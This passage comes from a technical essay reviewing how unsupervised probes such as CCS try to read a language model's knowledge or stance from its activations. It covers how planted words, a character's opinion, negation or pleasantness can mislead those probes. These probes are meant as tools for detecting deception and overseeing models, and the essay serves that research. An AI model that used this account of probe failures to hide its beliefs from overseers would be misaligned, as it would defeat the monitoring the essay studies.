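|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| City locations | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Dropping the consistency loss lowers performance by at most six points, while dropping the confidence loss lowers it by 26 to 35. This is odd if consistency identifies truth. The confidence loss must also do more than rule out the trivial 0.5 solution. A probe can reach that solution if θ shrinks to zero or points in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such directions always exist when there are fewer activations than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem blocked both routes by fixing the length of θ and removing those directions, but the last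 column shows that this did not make up for the missing confidence loss.

They then measured how closely each probe's direction aligned with the directions of highest variance, the top principal components. On the IMDB film reviews, probes trained on consistency alone were almost perpendicular to the top few. Adding the confidence loss increased the alignment. With the confidence loss alone, the average cosine similarity with the top principal component was above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute similarity of around 0.02.

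Consistency alone fails as a criterion because directions along which the activations hardly vary satisfy it easily. Projections onto such a direction are all close to zero, so every score is close to 0.5 and the two scores in each pair add up to about one. Schouten and Bloem argue for judging consistency relative to the amount of variation along a direction, and they recast CCS as an eigenvalue problem that does this.

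The confidence loss did well on its own partly because of the choice of datasets. Truth was a high-variance feature in all five, so a method that looks for high variance would find it. The consistency loss can still help. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer on Amazon reviews, the top principal component of the differences had an accuracy of only 53%, and the second had 92%. CCS reached 93%, so it must have found a more consistent direction instead of the one with the highest variance. It could do this because the top direction fitted the consistency loss poorly. But if the most salient feature takes opposite values in the two texts, as political camp does, the consistency loss doesn't steer CCS away from it. Canavan and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most of the methods they tested still find the most salient feature rather than the one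 specified in the prompt.

### How a feature shared by both texts gets through

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS learned to report the opinion of a character called Alice, even though both texts in each pair contained the same sentence about her. Each prompt gave her opinion before the answer, as in "Alice agrees" or "Alice disagrees". The result may seem surprising, because features shared by both texts, such as topic, cancel out. A direction that tracks only her opinion gives both texts the same score, which the consistency loss penalises unless that score is 0.5.

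The first theorem shows what kind of probe could do this. If h is 1 when Alice agrees, the theorem's probe gives a score of 1 to the "Agree" text when Alice agrees and to the "Disagree" text when she disagrees. In other words, it detects whether the answer matches what Alice said. Four prompts about rent caps are enough to show how this feature survives centring:

| Alice's opinion in the prompt | Answer at the end | Alice's opinion | Answer word | Match |
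|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice agrees | Agree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice agrees | Disagree | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Alice disagrees | Agree | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Alice disagrees | Disagree | −1 | −1 | 1 |

We can treat the last three columns as projections onto three separate directions. The two "Agree" texts average 0 on Alice's opinion, 1 on the answer word and 0 on the match. The two "Disagree" texts average 0, −1 and 0. Centring subtracts each group's averages from its texts, which sets the answer-word column to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

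The first two rows form one contrast pair and the last two another. Alice's opinion has the same value in both texts of each pair, so the difference is 0 and CCS can't use it. The match differs by 1 − (−1) = 2 when Alice agrees and by −1 − 1 = −2 when she disagrees. A probe along the match direction therefore gives the two texts in every pair opposite scores, and its final answer is always Alice's.

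For a linear probe to do this, the model must represent the match along a separate direction. A probe that used only the first two columns would compute αA + βW + γ, where A is Alice's opinion, W is the answer word and the Greek letters are constants. Its values for the two matching prompts add up to 2γ, and so do its values for the two mismatching ones, so it can't put both matching prompts above a threshold and both mismatching prompts below it. It can classify at most three of the four correctly. The mismatch is an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

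Marks tested whether models generally represent such combinations, and expected that they would not. The experiment put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained the word "not". Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although a model has no obvious reason to track this. They still did so after Marks centred the statements with and without "not" separately, as CCS does with its answer words. In the scrambled version of the model, probes for the combination did no better than the 75% that a simple linear rule achieves, so the representation seems to depend on something the model learned in training.

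The evidence from other models is weaker. One commenter, using an unnamed internal model, combined the Alice and Bob labels with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The commenter could read each feature with over 90% accuracy, but the combination with at most 75%. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

There are two main explanations for why a model would represent the combination. It may be useful for later computation, which seems plausible for answer words, since whether "Disagree" is a fitting answer depends on what came before it. Or it may be a by-product of interference. If a model computes Alice's opinion slightly differently depending on which answer word follows, and the difference is systematic, a probe can pick it up. *Compressed Computation* (2025) supports the second explanation with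 a toy network built to detect every pair of active inputs. A linear probe could also read off the XOR of two inputs, but it needed weights of up to 13.3 on the network's groups of neurons, compared with up to 4 for a single input. Training methods that penalise large weights would usually favour the single input.

This may explain why ordinary labelled probes tend to find simple features rather than combinations. CCS doesn't share this tendency, because centring removes the answer word and taking the difference within each pair removes whatever the texts share, which leaves only combinations to find.

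Removing the combinations as well would not solve the problem, because the intended feature is one of them. In the film-review datasets, the review is the same in both texts, and CCS is supposed to learn whether the answer word matches the review's sentiment. Likewise, if a model has a view on rent caps, that view is the same in both texts, and only its match with "Agree" or "Disagree" differs. Laurito and colleagues write out what remains of the pair difference after centring, assuming that the model represents such combinations along their own directions. Applied to rent caps, their expression has three terms. One tracks whether the answer matches the model's view, and another tracks whether it matches Alice's. The third combines the model's view, Alice's view and the answer word, and a probe that learned it would report whether the model and Alice hold the same view. All three can give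 a low CCS loss, and training favours whichever is most salient.

Even a probe that always matches Alice's answer may not be tracking her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that when the answer matches Alice's view, their prompts contain the same word twice, once in the sentence about Alice and once at the end. The probe could be detecting that repetition, which would not require the model to represent what Alice believes.

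## Experiments that plant a competing feature or opinion

A probe for the wrong feature can have a perfect loss, but training might rarely find one. Farquhar and colleagues tested how often it does in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by planting a second feature in the prompts and checking which of the two the probe learned.

In the first two experiments, the planted feature was assigned at random, so it was unrelated to the correct answer. A probe that has learned either one should therefore match the other only about half the time.

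Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They repeated the experiments on T5, which has 11 billion, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two simpler label-free methods. One takes the top principal component of the pair differences, and the other, k-means, sorts those differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 results, not just the run with the lowest loss.

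Laurito and colleagues later repeated the experiments, also with 50 probes per setting. They mainly used Mistral-7B and ran some of the tests on five other models, all much smaller than Chinchilla.

### Random words

The first experiment used pairs of prompts about film reviews. Each prompt contained a review, then the words "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", and then one of the two answers. In the modified version, Farquhar and colleagues ended both prompts with "Banana" in half of the pairs and with "Shed" in the other half.

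Without the extra words, all three label-free methods classified the reviews by sentiment with high accuracy, using activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The top principal component and k-means sorted the reviews by the planted word instead. The CCS probes fell into two groups, and a substantial number identified the planted word 100% of the time. All 50 probes had the same training data and loss function, so only their random starting weights can explain the difference.

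The word "Banana" has nothing to do with what the model knows about a film review, so this experiment clearly shows that CCS can learn something other than knowledge. It is also an extreme case, because the activations come from the last token, which in these prompts belongs to the planted word, so the probe reads the model's state just as the model processes that word.

On DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of encyclopedia articles, however, the correct choice remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, and the planted word came second. The top principal component and k-means still predicted the correct choice well, while CCS sometimes found one feature and sometimes the other. The extra words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, although some of its CCS probes learned them too.

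Laurito and colleagues replicated the effect with random words from a large text corpus. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 53% on sentiment and the top principal component 51%, while a probe trained with labels reached 94%. The activations therefore still contained the sentiment, but the label-free methods no longer found it. Results were similar for the other five models.

### An explicit opinion

The second experiment replaced the random word with a character's opinion of the review. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and added that everyone agrees with her and always copies her answers. Each review had either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" after it, chosen at random, and then the question "What do you think?" The last line was "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

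On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS probes no longer fell into two groups. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in every layer of Chinchilla they tried, and a broadly similar pattern when the task was answering questions about a passage or classifying topics. One mention of Alice's view was also enough to mislead probes on T5. Farquhar and colleagues stated her view five times for T5-FLAN-XXL, which needed more emphasis, using sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". Even then, its CCS probes were more divided than those on the other two models.

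This experiment bears more directly on stance than the first, because the probe picks up an opinion on the right question, but the opinion is Alice's rather than the model's. Alice's verdicts were random, so the model's own reading of the reviews cannot explain why the probe matches them. If a researcher collected statements about rent caps from news articles, each followed by a sentence such as "The landlords' association disagrees," CCS might find a direction that divides the statements cleanly, but the scores would not show that the opinions were the landlords'.

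Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect only the repetition of "positive" or "negative" and not an opinion. Stating Alice's view several times cannot rule this out, since each added statement also repeats the word. Writing that Alice loved or hated the film would be more informative, because neither "loved" nor "hated" is among the possible answers.

Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a maths question, two proposed solutions, and the claim that the first was more correct than the second. The two texts in each pair ended with "True" and "False". They added a sentence saying that a professor had given a particular number as the answer, which matched one of the solutions, picked at random. "True" fits the professor's view only if the number belongs to the first solution, so a probe cannot detect the match by simply comparing the last word with an earlier one. Most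 methods still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Word repetition is therefore unlikely to explain all effects of this kind, although a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the probes' outputs matched the professor's opinion.

Alice's introduction suggests a third explanation, that CCS recovered only the model's probable output. If everyone copies her answers, the most likely continuation of "I think it is" is whatever she said, so a probe that tracked the model's next-word prediction would match Alice too. However, the models in the replication did not generally copy her. A model that always did would be right about the sentiment half the time, but Phi-3's own answers were right 93% of the time without her opinion and 92% with it. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68% to 59% with her opinion.

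Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion affected the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and that the effect varied between models. For Mistral-7B, they write that adding her opinion left most CCS probes at chance on sentiment, but also that it influenced only a few of them. In their table, CCS averages 56% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 68% for the top principal component and 85% for the labelled probe.

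The 56% fits the first statement better. If no probe scored below 50% and the successful ones did as well as the labelled probe, at most about one in six succeeded. Both statements could be true if Alice's opinion kept most probes from finding the sentiment but did not make them track her view instead. But Laurito and colleagues say that their own correction, cluster normalisation, raises accuracy here because it removes the distraction of Alice's opinion, which would be a strange explanation if her opinion had distracted only a few probes.

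### An implicit opinion

In the third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but left her answer to the final question open. The task was to choose between two topics for a short text from DBpedia. Each prompt contained three worked examples and a new text, then ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'.

In the ordinary version, Alice gets all three examples right. In the modified version, she correctly identifies an album but calls an audio company an animal and a drinks company an album. According to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company" and will avoid it again in the next example. Every modified prompt includes this same explanation, so no planted word varies between prompts, and a probe must use the topic of the new text to follow Alice.

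Half of the new texts were about companies and half about other topics. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign of each probe using only the texts on other topics, where Alice is right. Accuracy near zero on companies would then mean that the probe's outputs matched Alice's answers.

Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, but were still accurate on the other topics. The top principal component and k-means still gave the correct answer for companies. The effect did not appear in the other two models. The probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate on all topics whether or not the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist, and the probes on T5 mostly learned whether a text was about a company.

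Word repetition cannot explain the Chinchilla result, because the prompt never states Alice's answer to the final question. The probes that track her opinion extend her political attitude to a new case. A probe would have to do the same to predict what landlords think of a housing policy they have not yet commented on, so this experiment is closer to a real study of opinions than the film-review experiment is.

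But the prompt says that Alice gives the other answer to avoid the word "company", not that she really thinks an audio company is an animal. The probes that follow her therefore track what she says rather than what she believes. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use CCS to find a sincere opinion behind an insincere answer.

A defender of CCS could reply that these probes are right. The last line of the prompt is about what Alice says, and after the explanation, the true version of that line is the one with the wrong topic. On this view, half the probes detect whether the sentence about Alice is true, and the other half detect the topic of the text. Both are sensible things to detect, but the random starting weights determine which one CCS finds, and the researcher cannot choose.

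Someone without labels could at least notice the split. If 50 probes agree about animals and films but disagree about companies, they have probably learned two different features. The disagreement doesn't show which feature, if either, represents the model's own view.

Laurito and colleagues could not replicate this experiment on three models. The probe results they give are for Mistral-7B, where most CCS probes were accurate in every setting and none came close to zero on companies. The top principal component was right about companies 100% of the time, even with the anti-capitalist prompt. The models' own answers, on the other hand, did follow Alice:

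| Model | Companies, ordinary prompt (%) | Companies, anti-capitalist prompt (%) | Other topics, ordinary prompt (%) | Other topics, anti-capitalist prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

With two choices, an accuracy below 50% means that the model usually gave Alice's answer. So on Mistral-7B, the probes recovered the correct topic while the model mostly output the wrong one. This counts in favour of CCS, although the model was completing a sentence about Alice from a prompt that specified how she would answer, and was not concealing anything.

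Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the different result. Alice's attitude may be much less prominent than the correct choice in a model with 7 billion parameters, while Chinchilla, with 70 billion, represents both clearly. The negative result on T5-FLAN-XXL, which has 11 billion, is consistent with this. But these models also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. If the explanation is right, the failure to replicate gives little reason to expect newer models to avoid the problem, because Chinchilla dates from 2022 and more capable models should be better at representing what other people would say.

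### Three wordings with nothing planted

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA without planting a feature. Its questions can lead people, and models trained on their writing, to repeat common misconceptions. The researchers gave the model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false.

The experiment compared three wordings. The default gave the question with no further instructions. The "literal" version began with an instruction to take each question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" version framed that instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. This text comes from the TruthfulQA paper, which had found that it improved models' answers, so a researcher might well choose it in good faith.

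On Chinchilla, the label-free methods, especially the top principal component and k-means, did poorly with the default wording and better with the other two. The literal wording helped without mentioning a professor, so the improvement did not depend on invoking a character. The differences were less systematic on the two T5 models, and on T5 itself most results were at chance whatever the wording.

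Farquhar and colleagues argue that the instruction should not affect a method that detects knowledge. This seems too strong, because a warning about myths could cause a model to evaluate whether a text is true when it otherwise wouldn't. The information in the model might then differ between the wordings, and if it did, a good probe should give different results.

Laurito and colleagues obtained results that favour another explanation, at least for Mistral-7B. They switched to CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, because they found many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. When they did use TruthfulQA, accuracy varied so much between probes that they drew no conclusion. The figures for the three wordings in their main experiment are accuracies in per cent:

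| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| The model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three wordings, so the instruction seems to have made the correct answer more prominent in the activations without making it easier for a linear probe to recover. The instruction did not improve the model's own answers either.

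With factual claims, a researcher who has some known answers can pick the prompt wording that gives the highest accuracy. Opinions have no known answers to check against. If the researcher asks the model to judge a statement about rent caps "as a careful policy analyst" in one prompt and simply asks whether it agrees in another, CCS may find two directions that classify many statements differently. The researcher can't use accuracy or the loss to tell which direction is closer to the model's own stance, if it has one.

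### From planted features to ordinary text

One objection to these experiments is that their prompts are artificial. Real prompts do not end in random words such as "Banana", and few introduce an expert whom everybody copies. In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call the random words "pretty heavy-handed" and accept that nobody checking a model for deception is likely to insert such distractions. They reply that ordinary datasets can contain patterns that nobody has noticed. For example, every question might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

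The artificial set-up also has an advantage, because experimenters who assign the feature at random can tell which feature the probe has learned. In a collection of real political statements, the ones a model agrees with may also be mostly left-wing or mostly polite, and a probe that tracks any one of these properties will appear to track the others. Random assignment avoids such correlations. But these experiments don't show how often ordinary text contains a feature more prominent than the one the researcher is looking for.

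Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural experiment, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They looked for signs that CCS was picking up the beliefs of people with that stance, but mostly found inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Their possible explanations include a wrong hypothesis, a model (Chinchilla) too weak to notice the pattern, a bug in their code, and probes that did not generalise from the training statements to the ones used to interpret them. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a 90 to 95% chance of being correct, and one gave it 75%.

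This attempt was closer to a study of real opinions than any of the experiments with Alice, and it deserves weight alongside the positive results. It is some evidence that CCS does not readily find a political group's beliefs when no prompt spells them out. It does not support the idea that CCS would find the model's own stance on such statements, because the probes found no stable direction.

Canavan and colleagues provide better evidence on how much a feature's prominence matters. Besides the professor's opinion, they tested two superficial changes to one of the solutions in each maths question, again choosing the solution at random. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five percentage points, and a change of tense changed it by less than two. Planting a feature is therefore not enough to make it dominate the results. The professor's opinion lowered accuracy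 much more, probably because the model represents it more strongly. Opinions are also common in political text.

Unplanted features can also interfere with label-free methods. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on sequences of computer commands produced by AI agents, some of them malicious. The methods did poorly even when half of the training examples were safe and half malicious, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to features such as the length of the answer.

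Their most relevant test for opinions used LIAR, a collection of real statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political label better than the factual one, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods, including CCS, still matched the political label better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components.

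The comparison somewhat favours political leaning over truth, because an 8-billion-parameter model may often lack the information needed to determine whether a politician's claim is correct, while the claim's leaning is usually apparent from its wording. But a study of hidden opinions would have the same imbalance, because the political leaning of a statement about rent caps is easy to recognise, while any stance the model has on it may be weak or absent.

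## Re-analyses on ordinary datasets

On an ordinary dataset, experimenters have no planted feature to look for in a probe's answers, so they have to infer what the probe relies on. One way is to remove part of the method and see whether the results get worse.

### How much the CCS objective adds

In the 2022 tests, the top principal component of the pair differences was almost as accurate as CCS, although finding it uses neither of the two CCS losses. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* describes this simpler method as roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, and its own experiments gave largely similar results. Contrast pairs and principal component analysis therefore seem to be enough to achieve most of CCS's accuracy.

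A ratio of accuracies overstates how close a method comes to CCS, because random guessing would be 70% as accurate as CCS. Counting only accuracy above 50% lowers the top principal component's ratio, but the component still achieves more than 90% of CCS's gain over chance.

Researchers had already found a gender direction in word vectors by computing the top principal component of the differences within ten pairs such as "she" and "he". Those differences all point from male to female, so a plain average would also reveal the direction. Averaging fails for contrast pairs, because "Agree" minus "Disagree" points towards the model's preferred answer on some statements and away from it on others, and centring makes the average difference exactly zero. The direction therefore has to be found from the spread of the differences.

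Farquhar and colleagues also compared the two methods' answers and found that they agree more often than expected by chance. Accurate methods often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 82% of yes-no questions. Agreement above that level means the methods tend to make the same mistakes, as they would if they had found similar directions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS does not exploit a consistency structure specific to knowledge.

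Consistency may still be useful, since the top principal component also favours directions along which the two texts have opposite values. Schouten and Bloem found the two methods about equally accurate when the activations came from the answer word. At the full stop after it, the top principal component was right 56% of the time on number comparisons and 51% on city locations, while CCS typically reached 92% and 98%. The near-tie of 2022 therefore depends on reading the activations at the answer word, where the choice of answer is the main difference between the texts.

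### Directions that have learned nothing

CCS should also beat an untrained probe. In 2023, one researcher reran a modified version of the original code on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. Untrained probes, with random directions, averaged about 75% on some of these datasets. Fry and colleagues' average of 64% came from a broader comparison.

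CCS still did better than random directions. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together also did about as well on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone, so it had found something the datasets have in common. Burns replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five, and doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns saw the random directions' success as further evidence that directions with high accuracy can be quite salient.

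A simple model shows how salient. Suppose each pair difference has a component of length m that points towards the correct answer, plus noise of total length s spread evenly over very many other directions. If we pick a direction at random and use labels to choose its sign, its average accuracy is

½ + arctan(m/s) / π

which is exactly 75% when m = s. In other words, random directions average 75% when the feature accounts for half of the squared length of the differences. For 64%, the feature needs to account for only 18%. Real noise is less even than this, but the formula applies to any two-valued feature. If political camp made up half of the squared length in a set of policy statements, a random direction would sort them by camp with 75% accuracy.

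### Twenty perpendicular directions

The same researcher then tested whether the direction CCS finds is the only good one. The researcher trained one probe, then a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to 20. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% at the first step, and average accuracy fell only slightly over the series.

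Burns suggested that a model might represent only a few truth-like features, in which case a little extra information would be enough to pick out its beliefs. The researcher argued that this looked too optimistic, because there were at least 20 candidates and combinations of them were often good candidates too.

Burns objected that 20 directions need not represent 20 different features. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them, and the resulting probes may all classify the texts the same way. For example, suppose that in two dimensions, true texts lie at (1, 1) and false texts at (−1, −1). The horizontal and vertical directions are perpendicular, and each separates the texts perfectly, but there is only one feature, which lies along the diagonal.

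In this example, removing the diagonal would put every text at (0, 0) and leave nothing to classify. Similarly, when the researcher took the difference between the average true and average false activations in the real data and removed that direction from all the activations, the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. The researcher concluded that one direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS fails to find it. Burns took the result as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature.

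A commenter then simulated data in which two separate coordinates each partly predicted the label. Removing the difference between the class averages again left no decent linear classifier, so this result is consistent with either one feature or several. The researcher agreed that the effect isn't specific to neural networks, but noted that it can fail, for example when outliers distort the averages.

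A better test would be to check whether the 20 probes give the same answers to individual questions. Accuracy alone can't show this, because two probes that are each right 91% of the time may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 18% of the questions. For opinions, the statements they disagree on could be the ones where the model's own stance differs from a more familiar view.

The probes were also less consistent than their training objective suggests. On new questions, their CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every text a score of 0.4. They often scored both answers to a question as true, or both as false. They were still usually right, because the final answer depends only on which score is higher. The loss on new pairs is therefore a poor way to screen opinion probes, since an informative probe can have a high loss.

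Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that an unsupervised method need not separate training data from test data, because researchers can always train on the questions of interest. This is reasonable if the aim is correct answers. But if a researcher trains CCS on the rent statement itself and the two scores add up to one, the training may have produced that consistency, so it is weak evidence that the model represents a stance.

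### Plain sentences and their negations

Most of the 2022 datasets used long prompts with an answer at the end. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) instead paired simple statements about science and companies with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". It tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. CCS consistently reached a low loss, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

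| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average score, plain sentences | Average score, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 57 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half the sentences in each group are true, so a probe for truth should average around 0.5 on both. In the first two rows, the probes instead detected whether a sentence contained a negation. In the third, they achieved a low loss in some other way.

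Centring is supposed to prevent probes from detecting negation, and Levinstein and Herrmann did centre and rescale the activations. For a linear probe, centring makes the average of θ · z + b identical in the two groups, so average scores of 0.99 and 0.01 would be possible only if a few extreme outliers balanced all the other sentences. But the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 neurons. This made them non-linear and able to distinguish two groups of activations that have the same average but are distributed differently. Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and describe the outcomes as similar, so the low accuracy is probably not limited to these probes. However, the evidence that probes detected negation despite centring is stronger for the non-linear ones.

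Training probes on labeled data didn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on six datasets with few negations and tested them on scientific facts. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on the original facts but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated ones. A probe that ignored negation would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes responded to negation, but not nearly enough. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

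A study of opinions could have the same problem if it paired "Rents should be capped" with "Rents should not be capped". A probe that detected "not" would have a low loss. If most of the statements without "not" happened to express left-wing positions, the probe would also appear to detect political leaning.

### Consistency as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem compare the sums and differences of the paired activations to judge consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction.

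Put the centred "Agree" activations in a matrix X⁺, with one row for each statement, and the "Disagree" activations in a matrix X⁻ in the same order. Then form the sums and differences of the rows:

C = X⁺ + X⁻

D = X⁺ − X⁻

If a feature has opposite values in the two texts, it cancels out in C and doubles in D. If both texts share it, as they share a topic, it doubles in C and cancels out in D. A good direction v is therefore one along which the differences vary more than the original activations do. For a direction of length one, the gain is

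|Dv|² − |X⁺v|² − |X⁻v|² = −2 Σ (v · z⁺)(v · z⁻)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The best direction is an eigenvector of the matrix

M = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)

which means that multiplying it by M changes its length, and possibly its sign, but keeps it on the same line: Mv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is exactly the gain above. Solving the equation produces a full set of perpendicular directions, ranked by λ. A large positive λ means that the two texts tend to have opposite values along that direction, and a negative λ means that they tend to have the same value. If λ is near zero, the values are unrelated or hardly vary. Starting from the sums instead gives the same directions in reverse order.

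Schouten and Bloem also try a second version, which divides by the original variation instead of subtracting it. The four directions from the rent example show how the versions differ. The figures are averages per pair:

| Direction | Variation of the activations | Variation of the differences | Gain (λ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political camp | 18 | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| The model's own side | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
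| Topic, shared by both texts | 50 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Unrelated values in the two texts | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Using the top principal component would select the last direction, whose differences vary most. Both new versions avoid this mistake, but the gain is still higher for political camp than for the model's own side, at 18 to 2. The ratio is 2, its maximum, for both, and consistency cannot break the tie. With few pairs and many dimensions, the tie is far larger, because almost any way of sorting the pairs has some direction with a ratio of 2.

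Schouten and Bloem compared both versions with CCS on nine datasets, using Llama-2-7b and 30 random starting points for each CCS probe. These are accuracies in per cent on five of the datasets, with activations from the answer word:

| Dataset | CCS, lowest | CCS, median | CCS, highest | Top principal component | Gain version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
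| IMDB reviews | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The eigenvalue methods match the accuracy of CCS on datasets where CCS is reliable, and fall within its range of accuracies on the others. On SNLI, CCS probes trained on the same data with the same loss ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy, depending only on their random starting point. An eigenvalue calculation has no random starting point, so it gives the same directions every time. However, it is no more accurate than a typical CCS probe, and it still leaves the sign ambiguous because v and −v have the same eigenvalue.

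The list of eigenvalues is more useful than the gain in stability. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ consistently in one main way. On SNLI, the eigenvalues declined more gradually. Schouten and Bloem consistently saw flatter eigenvalue distributions on datasets where CCS was less reliable.

A researcher could run this check on statements of opinion, since it requires no labels. A flat distribution of eigenvalues would be a reason not to trust the leading direction. A single dominant eigenvalue would be harder to interpret, because it doesn't identify the feature that the direction represents. In the rent example, eigenvalues of 18 and 2 would look like a clean result, but the leading direction would represent political camp.

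### Pleasant and unpleasant events in COPA

COPA tests common-sense reasoning about causes and effects. Each question describes a situation and offers two possible causes or effects, and the two texts in a contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Two of its eigenvalues stood out from the rest. The leading direction was right only 53% of the time, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions on which it separated the two choices most strongly. Here are four of them, with the projections onto that direction:

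| Situation | Option with the higher value | Value | Option with the lower value | Value | More plausible option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. | 3.23 | His guests were gracious. | −2.25 | Gracious |
| The scientist conducted an experiment. | She fabricated her data. | 3.91 | She validated her theory. | −2.94 | Validated |
| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. | 3.06 | I lit a candle. | −2.18 | Burnt dinner |
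| A man cut in front of me in the long line. | I confronted him. | 2.29 | I smiled at him. | −2.94 | Confronted |

The higher value always belongs to the less pleasant option, whether or not it is the right answer. When neither option is much more pleasant than the other, the values are close to zero. For "I pushed the gas pedal", they are 0.04 and 0.33, although the car accelerating is obviously a more likely effect than its door opening. Schouten and Bloem based this interpretation on reading examples and did not measure sentiment separately, but the examples are hard to explain otherwise.

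The second direction was right 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes at 68%. The second principal component of the differences did about as well, at 71%. So the model represented the right answer to some extent, but along a less prominent direction, and most CCS probes missed it. RTE shows the same pattern, with 49% accuracy for the first principal component and 68% for the second, although it is unknown what the first component tracks on that dataset.

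The choices in COPA's questions differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, even though nobody inserted a competing feature into the dataset. The answers to many political questions also differ in pleasantness. If one answer to a question about rents mentions evictions and the other mentions new homes, a direction for pleasantness could separate them even if the model has no view on housing policy.

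The COPA case also suggests a partial remedy, examining several directions instead of only the first. But Schouten and Bloem could tell that the second direction was the one for correct answers because they had the answers. For opinions, a researcher could read the most extreme examples along a direction and might well recognise pleasantness, but would find it much harder to tell the model's own stance from that of a group that usually agrees with it, because the examples would look nearly the same.

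If experimenters know what the competing feature is, they can vary it deliberately. Schouten and Bloem did this with negation, using four versions of each statement about a city, which named either the correct or an incorrect country, with or without a "not". The leading direction separated true statements from false ones. The second tracked whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third whether it contained a "not". This design addresses the kind of confusion Levinstein and Herrmann encountered, at least for a feature that someone has thought of in advance.

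### CCS in a 2026 benchmark

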